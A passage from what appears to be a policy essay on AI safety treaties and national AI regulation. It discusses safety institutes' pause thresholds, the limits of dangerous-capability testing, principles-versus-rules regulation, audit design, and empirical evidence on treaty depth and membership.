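The outline leaves the institutes to set the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulation at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The outline also gives no number for "unacceptable", and its listed provisions include no money for the institutes.

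A more serious difficulty is that the institutes must be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but testing is still immature. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A strict institute could therefore pause every model above the threshold, turning the treaty into a compute cap, while a lenient one could accept any test results that showed no problems and pause nothing.

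Better tests would narrow this gap. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could build a weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would probably be too slow to repeat for every new model.

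The treaty also depends on the United States and China joining, and it leaves enforcement to each state, so an American developer would pause only if the American government forced it to. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but under their outline it could not order the pause.

### From principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues, writing about one country's rules for its developers, propose combining forms over time. They would begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how each developer interpreted these principles, perhaps with officials permanently based in the developer's offices. Meanwhile, the government would urgently build up the regulator's expertise. Specific rules would gradually replace many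 of the principles as good practice became clearer. A few rules could apply from the start, such as one listing the information developers must report about their models.

A state that promised to follow this plan would be making a process pledge that starts broad and becomes narrower, along with an input pledge to fund the regulator. The argument for the plan is that the risks are poorly understood, many safety methods are new, and developers are best placed to improve them. A detailed rule written too early could lock in a poor method and encourage developers to do only what the rule requires. Schuett and colleagues also think regulators can judge a developer's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules for them.

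Regulators would face the plan's greatest demands when they know the least. A duty to keep risk "acceptable" achieves little unless someone in government can recognise a bad interpretation of it. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' interests differ from the public's, and that this supports either principles or rules. Developers may abuse the freedom that a principle gives them, but they may also exploit loopholes in a rule.

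Nuclear regulation in the United States developed in the opposite direction. It began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s. The detailed rules had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident, and critics considered them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues explain that the regulator's experts initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology first. In AI, the companies know more than regulators. But that gap can narrow, and a government with an institute like Britain's may be ready for more specific rules than it was in 2024.

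Principles work less well between states, because no regulator has the authority to tell a sovereign government what "acceptable" means. The nearest equivalent is a framework convention, in which states accept vague duties first and specify them in later protocols. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, added numerical targets for cutting emissions to the earlier UN climate convention. Scholefield and colleagues cite legal scholars who recommend listing the intended protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them, so that the vague stage does not last indefinitely.

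A single state could similarly promise a law with a general duty by the end of 2027, yearly audits of developers from 2028, and specific rules on testing, security and incident reports by 2030. Outsiders could then check its progress before anyone knew what the rules would contain.

### Keeping only the easy clauses

A combined pledge lets a government claim success for the parts that were easiest to keep. State B could pay the 30 million, carry out its tests, issue its orders and publish its audit while a model that breaks the limit is on the market. A minister could then announce that the government had kept four clauses out of five, or 80 per cent of its pledge.

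Clause 5 is meant to make this harder. The audit office reports on the limit first and gives no overall score, so the broken clause appears at the top. The minister can still count clauses, but journalists and other governments can answer with an official finding. This works only if the audit office is independent. Drafters should also avoid adding minor clauses, since keeping ten easy promises would raise the minister's 80 per cent to 93.

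### Depth and membership

Demanding clauses may also discourage states from joining. Downs and colleagues share the usual view that governments have to choose between a deep treaty with few members and a shallow one with many. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this view on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They counted how many states had ratified each one by 2006, controlling for its subject and how long it had been open.

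| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | no significant difference |
| Enforcement | no significant difference |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Technical or financial help for any member | 79% more |
| Technical or financial help for developing countries | 648% more |

Only the numerical targets support the usual view, and other features can offset their effect. In this model the effects multiply, so a treaty with targets and help for any member would attract about 25 per cent more ratifications than one with neither (0.70 × 1.79 = 1.25). On this evidence, the signatories of an AI treaty should be cautious about dropping verification to attract members. They might gain more by offering to train other states' testers.

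The study has limits that matter for AI. It covers only treaties that states managed to conclude, so the hardest problems may be missing. Bernauer and colleagues admit that many monitoring and enforcement clauses may be too weak to deter states from joining, and inspectors in data centres would be far more intrusive. Negotiators may also have softened targets to attract members, in which case the study underestimates how much strict targets deter states. The figure of 648 per cent probably overstates the effect of such help, because negotiators are most likely to offer it when they already want many developing countries to join.

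The study also counts every ratification equally, although the reach of an AI pledge depends on which states join. The Kyoto Protocol had 109 ratifications in the study's data, more than the 64 the model predicted, but the United States had not ratified it.

Bernauer and colleagues cite a formal model by Gilligan in which the conflict between depth and membership arises only if every member has to adopt the same level of policy. Drafters of AI safety pledges can therefore set lower minimums for poorer states on money and staff. They should be more careful about letting capability limits vary, since developers could move to the state with the loosest limit.

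Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives for states that do not otherwise want to join. Under one proposal in their review, an international organisation would certify states that meet common standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A developer's home government would then have to weigh the burden of a strict limit against the loss of customers abroad. The threat would be weak if only small markets joined, but much stronger if the United States or China did.
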